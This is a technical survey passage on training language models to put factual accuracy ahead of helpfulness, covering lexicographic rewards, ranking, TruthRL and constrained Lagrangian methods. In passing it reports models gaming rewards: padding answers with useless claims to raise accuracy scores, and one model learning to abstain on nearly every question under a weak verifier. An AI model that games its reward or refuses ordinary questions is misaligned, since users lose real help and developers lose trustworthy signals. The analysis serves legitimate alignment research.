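Training needs a single number for each answer, but if both scores are continuous, no formula can combine them into one number that respects the priority ordering. Suppose such a formula existed. For each factuality score s, the numbers it gives for helpfulness scores h = 0 and h = 1 would be the ends of an interval. Intervals for different values of s could not overlap, because every answer with a higher s must outrank every answer with a lower one. Each interval would therefore contain at least one fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers) that no other interval contains. But all the fractions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, while the values of s between 0 and 1 cannot. There are more intervals than fractions, so the formula cannot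 exist. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* that a lexicographic order over three continuous scores likewise cannot be reduced to one over two.

The same obstacle arises for policies. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective by which rankings of policies each can express. They prove that some lexicographic orderings of policies' average scores can't be reproduced by any function that gives each policy a single number, even one that isn't a weighted sum. They also suspect that the most expressive kinds of objective can't be efficiently optimized in general, so a developer who can state a strict priority may not be able to train on it.

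*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) traces the problem to one assumption of expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if someone's preferences satisfy four axioms, each option can be given a single score so that the person always prefers the option with the higher average score. One of these axioms, continuity, requires that if A is better than D and D is better than B, then some gamble between A and B is exactly as good as D. Strict priority breaks this axiom because any chance of getting B, with its false claims, makes the gamble worse than D, the refusal. With no chance of B, the gamble is just A, which is better than D.

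Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences without continuity can still be represented, but only by a list of scores compared in order. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom they call Safety First, under which any chance of an unsafe outcome is worse than every safe prospect. The list then needs only two scores, first the probability of staying safe and then the expected value if nothing unsafe happens. If "unsafe" means containing a false claim, this is the priority ordering over policies.

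Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that lexicographic objectives keep a useful property of ordinary rewards. In a decision process with finitely many states and suitable discounting, a single policy that makes no random choices is optimal from every starting state. Constrained training instead limits average cost, so the best policy can depend on the mix of starting states and may need to make random choices. For a language model, each prompt is a starting state, so strict priority would not let spare accuracy on easy prompts make up for errors on hard ones. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only aims that people would never trade off, which may be uncommon in practice.

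### When a large weight is enough

A weighted sum can reproduce the order over single answers if factuality takes a finite number of separate values. If different values are always at least δ apart and h runs from 0 to 1, then

reward = W × s + h

ranks answers correctly whenever W is greater than 1/δ. For error counts, δ is 1, so the penalty has to exceed 1, as before. The share of correct claims needs a far larger weight. Among answers with up to 24 claims, two different shares can be as close as 22/23 and 23/24, which are 1/552 apart, so W would have to exceed 552.

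How training treats each answer depends on the reward values as well as the order of the answers. The table compares a penalty of 1.01 per error with rewards based only on rank, which are evenly spaced from 1 for the best answer to 0 for the worst.

| Answer | Errors | h | Rank | Reward from rank | Advantage | Reward at w = 1.01 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.50 | 0.80 | +0.73 |
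| C | 0 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.67 | +0.17 | 0.45 | +0.38 |
| D (refusal) | 0 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.10 | +0.03 |
| B | 2 | 0.95 | 4 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −1.07 | −1.14 |

With the penalty, B lowers the group mean so much that training slightly reinforces the refusal, whereas training with rank rewards makes the refusal less likely.

A larger penalty also reduces the influence of helpfulness on training. If the algorithm divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, the gap between A and the refusal shrinks from 1.0 at a penalty of 1.01 to 0.08 at a penalty of 10. A developer who wants a strict order over answers should therefore set the weight only slightly above the minimum.

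But that minimum penalty is not enough to give factuality strict priority when comparing policies. Training maximizes the average reward, and a model cannot identify its false claims in advance. At a penalty of 1.01, an answer with an h of 0.80 earns more on average than a refusal if it averages fewer than about 0.69 errors. A penalty of 10 lowers this limit to 0.07. No finite penalty lowers it to zero, because average error counts can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, unlike the whole-number counts for single answers. For most applications this leniency is welcome, since a model that refused whenever an error was possible would be of little use.

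### Ties, bins and tolerances

Helpfulness only matters when answers tie on factuality, and a fine-grained score rarely produces ties. An answer with 23 of 25 claims correct (0.920) outranks one with 22 of 24 correct (0.917), even if the second is far more useful. If the verifier returns a probability with several decimal places, almost no two answers tie, and the model learns almost nothing about helpfulness. Hüyük and colleagues make the same point about lexicographic models with many criteria, where those far down the list seldom affect the outcome.

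Error counts tie more often. If each claim independently has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, two 20-claim answers have the same number of errors 31 per cent of the time. At 32 per cent, roughly the error rate of the main model Chen and colleagues trained at Meta, they tie 13 per cent of the time. Because helpfulness only breaks ties, it has the least influence on the models and prompts with the most errors.

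A developer can create more ties by sorting factuality scores into bins. Each answer belongs to one bin, so the ranking stays consistent, and because there are finitely many bins, a weighted sum can reproduce it. The bin width is hard to choose. With bins of 0.10, the share of correct claims puts A (1.00) and B (0.917) in the same bin, and B ranks first because it is more helpful. With bins of 0.05, A ranks first. Extra errors within a bin carry no factuality penalty, but at its edge a tiny difference in accuracy outweighs any difference in helpfulness. Padding can also move an answer into a higher bin. The 24 useless claims from the earlier padding example would raise B's score to 0.958, which puts it in A's bin even at the narrower width. B then ranks first unless the padding lowers its helpfulness to 0.80 or less.

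Another option is to treat two answers as tied if their factuality scores differ by less than some tolerance. This avoids fixed edges, but the resulting preferences can go round in a circle, as Hüyük and colleagues show. In a version of their example for factuality, the tolerance is 0.05 and there are three answers:

- X, with 90 per cent of claims correct and an h of 0.9;
- Y, with 94 per cent correct and an h of 0.6;
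- Z, with 98 per cent correct and an h of 0.3.

X and Y tie on factuality, so X wins on helpfulness. Y and Z also tie, so Y wins. But Z beats X on factuality because their scores differ by 0.08, which is more than the tolerance. No reward can match all three preferences, and a program that sorts the answers may give a different order depending on which pair it compares first. Measuring the tolerance from the most accurate answer in the group prevents this cycle. Y and Z then tie for first on factuality, and the order is Y, Z, X. However, the order of two answers can now change with the other answers in the group.

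A developer can also estimate a tolerance from people's choices. Hüyük and colleagues fitted a two-level ordering to about 2.45 million comparisons implied by decisions on who received a donated liver in the United States. The first level was almost entirely the patient's need, measured by expected survival without a transplant, and the second was mostly the expected benefit. A difference in need of more than 65 days outweighed almost any difference in benefit. For differences in need below about 60 days, need and benefit traded off at a nearly constant rate. A developer could study choices between answers this way, provided that the people choosing know which claims are false.

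### Re-ranking sampled answers

The most literal implementation sorts the answers in each group. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) use this approach mainly for maths and logic problems. A program first checks each final answer. A separate model then reads several answers together and ranks their quality. The training code combines the results in three steps:

1. Correct answers go above incorrect ones.
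2. Among correct answers, those in a shorter length bin go first.
3. The ranking model's order decides between answers that are still tied.

Exact lengths hardly ever tie, so without length bins the quality ranking would have almost no effect on the order of correct answers.

Niu and colleagues turn the ranks into rewards in two ways. One spaces them evenly from 1 to 0, as in the table above. The other keeps the program's score for correctness and adds a bonus:

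τ × tanh(number of ranks / rank − 1).

Tanh levels off at 1, so the bonus never exceeds τ. In a group of four, the answers get bonuses of about 1.00, 0.76, 0.32 and 0 times τ. If τ is smaller than the gap between the scores for correct and incorrect answers, the bonus can't lift an incorrect answer above a correct one.

Groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong still contribute to training, since their answers get different ranks. This matters because, with an ordinary pass-or-fail reward, the share of prompts with mixed results fell below 40 per cent late in training. However, evenly spaced ranks ignore how large the differences between answers are. If two error-free answers are next to each other in the ranking, their rewards differ by the same amount whether their helpfulness scores are 0.80 and 0.79 or 0.80 and 0.10.

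Ranking can also give a correct answer a negative advantage when the others in its group are better. Niu and colleagues therefore set a floor on the advantages of correct answers and a ceiling on those of incorrect ones. A factuality version would need to treat refusals carefully, because they contain no errors and would also benefit from the floor.

In experiments on 1.5- and 8-billion-parameter models, the method improved on GRPO and three related algorithms in maths and logic while using the fewest tokens. Adding the bonus to the correctness score worked better than using evenly spaced ranks alone. On open-ended writing, where no program can check the answer, ranking by preference alone improved results in most domains, but that test did not prioritise correctness. None of the experiments concerned factuality.

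### Gated Reward Accumulation

Another implementation withholds lower-priority rewards until the higher-priority reward reaches a threshold. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, call this Gated Reward Accumulation and use it to train agents that fix software bugs over many steps. The main reward is −2 if the agent never submits its work, −1 if it submits without changing anything, 0 if its change fails the tests and 10 if it passes. The agent also earns small rewards along the way, such as 0.1 for a correctly formatted step, but it keeps them only if it submits a code change.

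Unlike a hard gate, this rule still distinguishes between failures, through the main reward. For long answers, a similar rule could subtract 1 for each error and add h only if the answer contains no errors. A, C and D would keep their helpfulness scores, while B would get −2 and an answer with five errors would get −5. Helpfulness would not affect the reward for answers with errors, so two answers with the same number of errors would get the same reward.

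In Sun and colleagues' experiments, adding all the rewards together cut the completion rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, from 47.6 per cent before reinforcement learning to 1.4 per cent after 100 training steps. With the gated rule, it rose to 93.8 per cent after 75 steps, then dropped to 80.6 per cent by step 100. But the share of problems solved stayed at 0.2 per cent throughout, and on a second benchmark it stayed at zero. The gate prevented a collapse and taught the agent to hand in its work, but the work didn't improve. The agent solved so few problems that the top-priority reward of 10 could hardly guide training. These results don't concern factuality either.

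### TruthRL

The evidence on factuality comes from short questions. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a correct answer with +1, an abstention such as "I don't know" with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. This matches the priority ordering for answers that contain a single claim. The wrong answer ranks last because it contains an error, and the correct answer ranks above the abstention because it is more helpful.

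They trained models on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, using a language model as the verifier. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with retrieved documents, the share of wrong answers fell from 43.5 to 19.4 per cent, and the share of correct answers rose from 48.8 to 56.6 per cent. A reward that treated abstentions as wrong produced more correct answers (60.3 per cent) but also more wrong ones (39.5 per cent), because the model almost stopped abstaining. Across CRAG and three benchmarks not used in training, the three-level reward cut wrong answers from 54.1 to 18.8 per cent with retrieved documents. Without documents, it cut wrong answers from 53.1 to 20.5 per cent, but correct answers also fell slightly, from 32.1 to 31.0 per cent.

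Any reward a between −1 and +1 for abstaining keeps the same order, but the value of a changes when guessing is better than abstaining. If the model has a probability p of being right, the average reward for guessing is 2p − 1, so guessing is better when p is greater than (1 + a) / 2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of a on CRAG.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to guess (%) | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) | Correct minus wrong |
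|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 57.7 | 15.4 | 26.9 | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50 | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 50.5 | 33.7 | 15.8 | 34.7 |

As *a* approaches 1, the model should guess only when it is nearly certain, as strict priority over policies requires. Under KnowRL's rewards, guessing increases the expected reward only when the model's chance of being right is above about 67 per cent.

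Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. Their measure, correct minus wrong, favours that reward because it also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention counted as half a correct answer, the scores would be 38.5, 49.2 and 51.6, and the reward of 0.5 would score highest.

The confidence thresholds are approximate because the algorithm divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, the advantages after this division are the same for any abstention reward above −1. The exact reward matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

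Wei and colleagues also tested a lower-priority reward for good reasoning. Adding it to the main reward raised the reasoning score from 56.6 to 59.1 but lowered correct minus wrong from 37.2 to 36.1. A second version counted reasoning only for correct answers, multiplying their +1 reward by the reasoning score. Compared with the main reward alone, it lowered both measures, to 55.1 and 35.6. Under this version, a correct answer with poorly rated reasoning could earn little more than an abstention. Keeping the full point and adding a bonus for reasoning would have preserved the gap between the two.

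The three-level reward also depends heavily on its verifier. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model verifier with a simple rule-based checker, the model being trained learned to abstain on nearly every question. It answered only 3.6 per cent of them incorrectly, but almost none correctly.

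## Constrained training with a limit on factual errors

Under strict priority over policies, even a very rare error outweighs any gain in helpfulness. Constrained training is more lenient. The developer chooses how many errors the model may make on average, and training then makes the model as helpful as possible within that limit:

maximize average h − β × KL divergence,
subject to average errors per answer ≤ error limit.

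Both averages are taken over the training prompts and the model's sampled answers. The developer can also limit a different measure of error, such as the share of claims that are wrong, the sum of errors weighted by severity, or the share of answers with at least one error. As with caps, a limit on the share of wrong claims encourages padding, while a limit on the number of errors favours short answers.

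### From a limit to an error penalty

Reinforcement learning maximizes a single number, so the limit has to become part of that number. The Lagrangian method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, subtracts a charge for errors above the limit:

average h − β × KL divergence − λ × (average errors − error limit).

The multiplier, λ, can't be negative. While λ is fixed, λ × error limit is constant, so it doesn't affect which model scores best. Training therefore maximizes the average of the reward h − λ × errors, minus the KL penalty. This reward is the original weighted sum with w = λ, so the KL-regularized optimum has the same form as before.

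Constrained training differs by adjusting λ along the way. After each training step, the algorithm compares the average number of errors in recent answers with the limit:

new λ = old λ + step size × (average errors − error limit).

If an update would make λ negative, λ becomes zero. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1. An average of 0.8 errors raises λ by 0.03, and an average of 0.3 lowers it by 0.02. Ideally λ settles where the model just meets the limit, or at zero if the model stays below the limit without a penalty.

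Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) show in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* why this adjustment goes in the right direction. They treat the best achievable value of the expression above as a function of λ. Its slope is the limit minus the average cost of the optimal model at that λ. Its curvature is the variance of the cost among a prompt's answers, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A variance is never negative, so raising λ never raises the optimal model's average cost, and a simple search can find the λ that meets the limit. The proof requires at least one model whose average cost is strictly below the limit. A model that always refuses makes no errors, so any positive limit on factual errors satisfies this condition.

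With a constraint, the developer sets a limit on the number of errors, and training determines the penalty. A weighted sum instead requires the developer to choose the penalty in units of helpfulness reward, such as 0.10 per error, and find out after training how many errors remain. The error limit is easier to interpret because helpfulness scores have no natural unit. If a developer switches to a preference model whose scores are ten times as large, the penalty w has to be ten times as large too, but the error limit stays the same. Under a constraint, the penalty can also rise during training while the model makes many errors and fall as it improves.

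### What an average limit permits

For the four answers in the running example, with a perfect verifier, no KL penalty and a limit of 0.5 errors per answer, the best policy gives B, the answer with two errors, a quarter of the time and the error-free answer A otherwise. It averages exactly 0.5 errors and a helpfulness of 0.8375, compared with 0.80 for always giving A. The multiplier is 0.075, the penalty per error at which A and B tie in the weighted sum. It is also the rate at which average helpfulness rises as the limit is loosened. Raising the limit to 0.6 lets the model give B 30 per cent of the time, which adds 0.075 × 0.1, or 0.0075, to average helpfulness.

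The limit therefore holds on average, and a user who receives B still gets two false claims. An average of 0.5 errors guarantees only that at most half of the answers contain an error and at most a tenth contain five or more.

With a KL penalty, the other two answers also keep some probability. The next table shows the optimum for several limits, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the four answers equal probability.

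| Error limit | λ | Share of answer B (%) | Average h |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 81 | 0.92 |
| 1.0 | 0.073 | 50 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.128 | 25 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.221 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.5 | 0.79 |

When the limit is already strict, making it ten times stricter adds only about 0.12 to λ. No finite λ brings the average to exactly zero, because the probability of B always stays above zero.

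Unlike strict priority, an average limit also lets accuracy on easy prompts make up for errors on hard ones. If half of the training prompts are easy and average 0.1 errors, and the rest are hard and average 0.9, the model meets a limit of 0.5. But if 80 per cent of users' prompts are hard, the same model averages 0.74 errors in use. At the optimum, the model makes errors where they add the most helpfulness, which may be in medical answers. A developer can prevent this by setting a separate limit for medical prompts, with its own multiplier, or by giving medical errors more weight.

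A limit on each answer would rule B out, but it is much harder to train for. A language model gives some probability to nearly any text, so training can make a bad answer rare but can't easily exclude it. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) start with a limit on each answer, then replace it with a limit on the average because the strict version restricts every possible response.

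An average limit can also be too strict for the model. Suppose 32 per cent of a model's claims are wrong, roughly the rate of unsupported claims in the main model of Chen and colleagues at Meta. A 20-claim answer then averages 6.4 errors and a 6-claim answer 1.9. Suppose also that the model can only give one of these answers or refuse, with helpfulness scores of 0.80 for the long answer, 0.45 for the short one and 0.10 for a refusal. Under a limit of 0.5 errors on average, its best policy is to give the short answer 26 per cent of the time and refuse otherwise. A model that learns to drop its doubtful claims can do better, but it has to learn this before λ makes refusing more rewarding. A developer could start with a limit close to the model's current error rate and tighten it gradually.

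### Safe RLHF

Researchers first applied constraints of this kind to language models for purposes other than limiting factual errors. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) constrained reward models to limit over-optimization, in which a model keeps raising its score after its answers have stopped improving. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, used a constraint to limit harm. It became the template for most later methods, including those for factual errors.

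The procedure starts with crowdworkers marking each answer as safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm. One category covers misinformation about ethics, laws and safety, but factual errors in general don't count as harm. The workers then compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another in 69.0 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5 per cent of harmlessness comparisons, against 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

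Dai and colleagues train a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons. Comparisons show only which of two answers is worse, so they can't define a limit. For this reason, the cost model is also trained on the safe and unsafe labels, so that harmful answers score above zero and harmless ones below. A count of factual errors doesn't need this step because zero already means no errors.

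The ideal constraint would keep every answer's cost at or below zero, but Dai and colleagues also limit only the average cost. The limit was 0 in the first of three rounds of training and −3 in the other two, which left a safety margin.

Training then alternates between two updates. The first changes the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that judges each answer against a learned prediction instead of a group average. It combines helpfulness and cost as

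(helpfulness advantage − λ × cost advantage) / (1 + λ).

Dividing by 1 + λ turns the two coefficients into proportions. At λ = 1, each signal gets half the weight. At λ = 9, the cost signal gets 90 per cent of the weight, but the updates don't become ten times as large.

The second update changes λ. The algorithm keeps a moving average of recent costs. It raises λ if this average exceeds the limit and lowers λ otherwise. It updates the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive.

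The division also strengthens the KL penalty relative to the helpfulness reward as λ grows. Dai and colleagues apply half of the penalty to the reward and half to the cost, so the combined penalty keeps a coefficient of β/2 for any λ, while the weight on helpfulness shrinks. Relative to that weight, the KL coefficient is (1 + λ) × β/2, which rises from β at λ = 1 to 5β at λ = 9. A higher multiplier therefore also pulls the model more strongly towards the reference model, an effect that the simple derivation above doesn't include.

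They applied the method to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Over three rounds, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.1 to 2.5 per cent, and human evaluators rated the final model as much more helpful. In the third round, when the model was already safe, training focused on helpfulness.

Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjusted multiplier, according to comparisons by GPT-4. A weighted sum isn't necessarily worse, because a fixed weight equal to the right λ has the same optimum. The adjusted multiplier's advantage could come from changing the weight during training, from the normalization, or from testing only two fixed weights in the useful range. Adjusting λ at least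 saves the developer from having to find the right weight by trial and error.

### A limit on hallucinations that people miss

The closest test on hallucination uses questions about images. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a constraint to reduce the errors that people find hardest to detect. Its method, DAPO-V, builds on DAPO, a relative of GRPO that discards groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong.

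Pang and colleagues collected 2,728 examples, each with an image, a question and a reference answer. For each example with a false claim, five volunteers had 20 seconds each to judge whether the claim matched the image. The researchers classed the claim as an obvious hallucination if at least four volunteers judged it correctly. They classed it as an elusive one if no more than two did, or if three did but the median response was slow. For one picture of a boat, four volunteers rejected the claim that the sky was cloudless, but only one rejected the claim that the boat was wooden.

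The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 minus the volunteers' accuracy on that example, so it is 0.2 for a wrong answer about the sky and 0.8 for one about the boat. A correct answer has no penalty. The risk is the average penalty over the rated examples. Training maximizes the share of correct answers while keeping the risk at or below a limit.

Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compares each answer with the reference. It marks an answer as wrong if it adds false information, refuses unnecessarily or is incomplete, so the model being trained can't meet the budget by refusing. After each round of updates, the algorithm adds 0.1 × (risk − budget) to λ and keeps the result between 0 and 1. It smooths the risk over time. It measures the risk before DAPO discards any groups, because otherwise λ would depend only on questions to which the model being trained gives both right and wrong answers.

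Pang and colleagues also leave out the division by the group's standard deviation. In their reward, an answer's advantage is

(1 + λ × cost weight / share of rated examples) × (correctness − group's average correctness),

where correctness is 1 or 0. The first factor is the same for every answer in the group, so the division would cancel it and λ would have no effect. The same happens with h − λ × errors, for any positive λ, when all the answers in a group are equally helpful.

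The table compares the original models with ordinary DAPO, two fixed penalty weights and DAPO-V on test questions.

| Model | Measure (%) | Original | DAPO | Fixed weight 0.5 | Fixed weight 1 | DAPO-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | All questions correct | 57.5 | 70.0 | 72.3 | 73.6 | 72.8 |
| | Elusive questions correct | 27.9 | 44.5 | 47.1 | 50.7 | 54.2 |
| | Risk | 23.6 | 16.9 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 14.7 |
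| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | All questions correct | 66.9 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 78.3 |
| | Elusive questions correct | 37.9 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 59.6 | 64.7 |
| | Risk | 19.4 | 12.4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | All questions correct | 60.7 | 77.3 | 77.4 | 78.5 | 79.0 |
| | Elusive questions correct | 32.7 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 63.8 | 65.1 |
| | Risk | 23.2 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 12.3 | 11.8 |

DAPO-V had the lowest risk on all three models. On elusive questions, it beat ordinary DAPO by 5.8 to 9.7 percentage points but beat the better fixed weight by only 1.3 to 4.1 points. A fixed weight also gave higher overall accuracy than DAPO-V on both Qwen models. Most of the improvement over DAPO on the smaller Qwen model and on LLaVA therefore comes from penalizing elusive errors more heavily, and adjusting the penalty contributes less.

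The remaining errors also became easier to spot. Ten people judged sentences containing hallucinations from three versions of the LLaVA model, without knowing which version had written them. They detected 70 per cent of the original model's hallucinations, 60 per cent of those from ordinary DAPO and 77 per cent of those from DAPO-V. The models were prompted to guess boldly about unclear details, so these figures may not apply to ordinary descriptions.

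In theory, a smaller budget can't lead to a higher risk at the optimum, but in the experiments a budget of zero gave a higher risk and lower accuracy on elusive questions than a budget of 0.1. This suggests that training was still far from the optimum and that the budget worked partly by changing the course of training. Pang and colleagues don't say which budget produced the main results. If it was 0.1, all three models exceeded it on the test questions.

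DAPO-V also does not test the conflict between factuality and helpfulness, because its objective and its constraint both reward correct answers. For any question, the correct answer is best at every λ, and λ only changes how much each question counts in training. But in a long answer, an extra claim may increase both helpfulness and the number of errors.

Du and colleagues' method needs no sampled rewards and learns from pairs of answers in two stages. It first trains a model on helpfulness comparisons. For a given λ, the formula for the optimum expresses an answer's cost in terms of its helpfulness and its probabilities under the trained and reference models. The second stage uses this relation to train a new model on cost comparisons, with the first model supplying the helpfulness term, and then adjusts λ. They tested the method on safety data and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that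 invite common misconceptions. But they present the results as a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, so the experiments provide little evidence about a limit on the number of false claims in long answers.

### Multipliers that overshoot

The multiplier λ can overshoot because it responds to errors that the model has already made. While the average is above the limit, λ keeps rising, even if it is already high enough to bring the errors down. The model then becomes too cautious, λ falls, and the errors return. In the running example without a KL penalty, training leads the model to give B every time if λ is slightly below 0.075 and A every time if it is slightly above. Over many swings, the model can give B a quarter of the time on average, but the final model may always give B.

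Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain why smaller steps alone may not fix this. In the simplest problem of this type, one variable is adjusted to increase the product x × y and the other to decrease it. If both are updated at the same time in small steps, they circle the solution and drift outward. With a step size of 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by about 0.5 per cent at each step. Their average position over many steps can still be close to the solution, but a developer releases the last model and can't average the parameters of all the earlier ones. A KL penalty dampens the movement, but the standard method still has no general guarantee that the last model converges.

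Their remedy is an optimistic update, which anticipates the next change. In their experiments, λ responds to

2 × current excess − previous excess,

where the excess is the average cost minus the limit. Suppose a model exceeded the limit by 0.4 errors at the previous step and by 0.2 at the current one. The ordinary update raises λ in proportion to 0.2. The optimistic update leaves it unchanged, because the excess will reach zero at the next step if the trend continues.

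Li and colleagues prove that, when the algorithm can optimize the answer probabilities exactly, the last model approaches the optimum at an exponential rate. For a neural network, they prove only that the model gets within some distance of the optimum, which depends on the errors in each update. In their example with two answers, the more helpful one is allowed to appear at most 30 per cent of the time. The ordinary method keeps oscillating, while the optimistic one settles at the solution.

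They also trained Alpaca-7B with the published reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The optimistic method ended with better scores for both helpfulness and safety, but they had deliberately set a large step size for λ to make the ordinary method unstable. They used 0.5, whereas Dai and colleagues had used 0.01 and 0.04. The result shows that the optimistic update can work even with poor settings, but a developer with a slow, smoothed multiplier may gain much less from it.

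### A fixed penalty above the limit

Another repair removes the adjustment altogether. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep λ fixed and apply it only to the amount by which the average exceeds the limit:

average h − λ × max(0, average errors − error limit).

They call this a rectified penalty. Unlike the Lagrangian expression, it gives no credit for staying below the limit.

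In the running example without a KL penalty, the rectified penalty gives exactly the right answer for any λ above 0.075. Below the limit, giving B more often raises helpfulness without adding any penalty. Above it, the penalty for each extra error is larger than the gain in helpfulness, so the best policy again gives B a quarter of the time. A developer therefore needs only a λ that is large enough. With a Lagrangian, only λ = 0.075 is consistent with giving B a quarter of the time, and even then every other mix of A and B gets the same reward.

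Pandit and colleagues also prove that if h runs from 0 to 1, the optimal model can't exceed the limit by more than 1/λ. Breaking the limit can raise average helpfulness by at most 1, so the penalty for a larger excess would outweigh the gain. This bound guarantees an excess of no more than 0.1 errors only if λ is at least 10, although a much smaller value may be enough in practice. Their experiments use a moderate fixed λ chosen by trial.

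They criticize the Lagrangian method because its guarantees hold only on average over training steps, and because a single multiplier can't suit every prompt. The first criticism matches the analysis of oscillation by Li and colleagues. The second also applies to the rectified penalty, which uses one λ for all prompts. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint holds only on average across answers, so "certifiable" in their title doesn't mean that each answer is safe.

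The bound applies to the optimal model, which training still has to find. Each update applies the full penalty if the current average exceeds the limit and no penalty otherwise. With a λ of 10, the penalty for an error can jump from 0 to 10 when the average rises past the limit. The average could then swing above and below the limit, much as it does with an unstable multiplier. Smoothing the average or choosing a smaller λ should reduce the swings.

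In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the new model was preferred to Safe RLHF 54 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 59 per cent for harmlessness, with ties counted as half a win. It also gave answers labelled safe to 106 of 120 prompts designed to get around safety training, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. But Pandit and colleagues had replaced the cost model as well as the penalty, and they used their own cost model to label the answers in the second test.

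The new cost model may explain much of the gain. Safe RLHF's cost model accepted only 94 of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF model, while the new one accepted 786. Human experts confirmed 714 of those 786 as safe. Pandit and colleagues attribute the excessive rejections partly to learning from comparisons. Five answers give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so learning to rank one harmless answer below another can make the cost model classify it as unsafe. No experiment tests the rectified penalty separately by keeping the cost model fixed.

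### Limits with statistical confidence

A developer also has to estimate the average from a finite sample. Suppose 1,000 test answers average 0.48 errors, with a standard deviation of 1. The measured average is below a limit of 0.5, but the true average could easily be above it. For 95 per cent confidence that the true average is at most 0.5, the measured average has to be about 0.45 or lower.

Chittepu and colleagues describe an earlier method, HC-RLHF, that builds this kind of confidence requirement into training. They also describe RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. This matters because models with the same average can fail very differently. For example, a model could average 0.5 errors per answer by making a single error in half of its answers or by making ten errors in one answer out of twenty.

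A chance constraint limits how often failures occur. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, applies one to each prompt while the model is in use. The system samples and checks answers until it can show, at a chosen confidence level, whether the model's failure rate on that prompt is below or above the limit. It returns the model's next answer if the rate is below the limit, and gives no answer if the rate is above it or if the system reaches its sampling limit without a clear result. Mohandas reports that this reliably controlled the risk on short factual and multi-step questions, while rules that accept answers based on the model's confidence did not.

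The number of answers needed is a serious obstacle. With the statistical bound that Mohandas uses, certifying a failure rate of at most 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence takes nearly 300 answers, even if none contains an error. A simpler test that fixes the number of answers in advance would need only 29, but the system could not check the result after every answer and stop early.

Long answers make the problem worse. In the earlier example of 20 claims with a 5 per cent error rate, 64 per cent of answers contain an error, so the system would reject such a prompt under any reasonable limit. A developer could count an answer as a failure only if it has, say, a serious error or more than two minor ones. The same definition works in training if the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, because the average cost is then the failure rate, which the ordinary multiplier can limit.

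### Solving for λ without training

A developer can also find λ before changing the model. Chittepu and colleagues do this with Lagrangian reward augmentation (LARA). They take a small set of prompts, sample several answers to each from the reference model, and score every answer for helpfulness and cost. The formula for the optimum then gives an estimate of the average cost at any λ without further sampling, and a binary search finds the value that meets the limit.

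In the running example, suppose β is 0.1 and the limit is 0.5 errors. A search between 0 and 1 first tries a λ of 0.5, at which the optimal model averages almost no errors, and then 0.25, at which it averages 0.06. Both are too strict. At 0.125 the average is 0.53, slightly too high, so the right λ is between 0.125 and 0.25. After ten trials the search has located λ, which is about 0.128, to within 0.001. This method is attractive for long answers because checking the claims, which takes the most work, happens only once.

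When a user sends a prompt, LARA samples several answers and returns the one with the highest h − λ × cost. This only approximates the optimum used to calculate λ. In the running example, picking the best of eight samples at λ = 0.128 returns A whenever A is among them. It returns B about 10 per cent of the time and averages 0.19 errors, so it is stricter than the limit requires.

Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA with a limit on harm, using two models of about 3 billion parameters. When they chose the best of several samples using the calculated λ (0.6 for Llama-3.2-3B), the responses just met the limit. Smaller values violated it, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. As scored by published reward and cost models, this approach did better than the other methods that leave the model unchanged, although training with Safe RLHF gave the best overall balance between helpfulness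 and harm.

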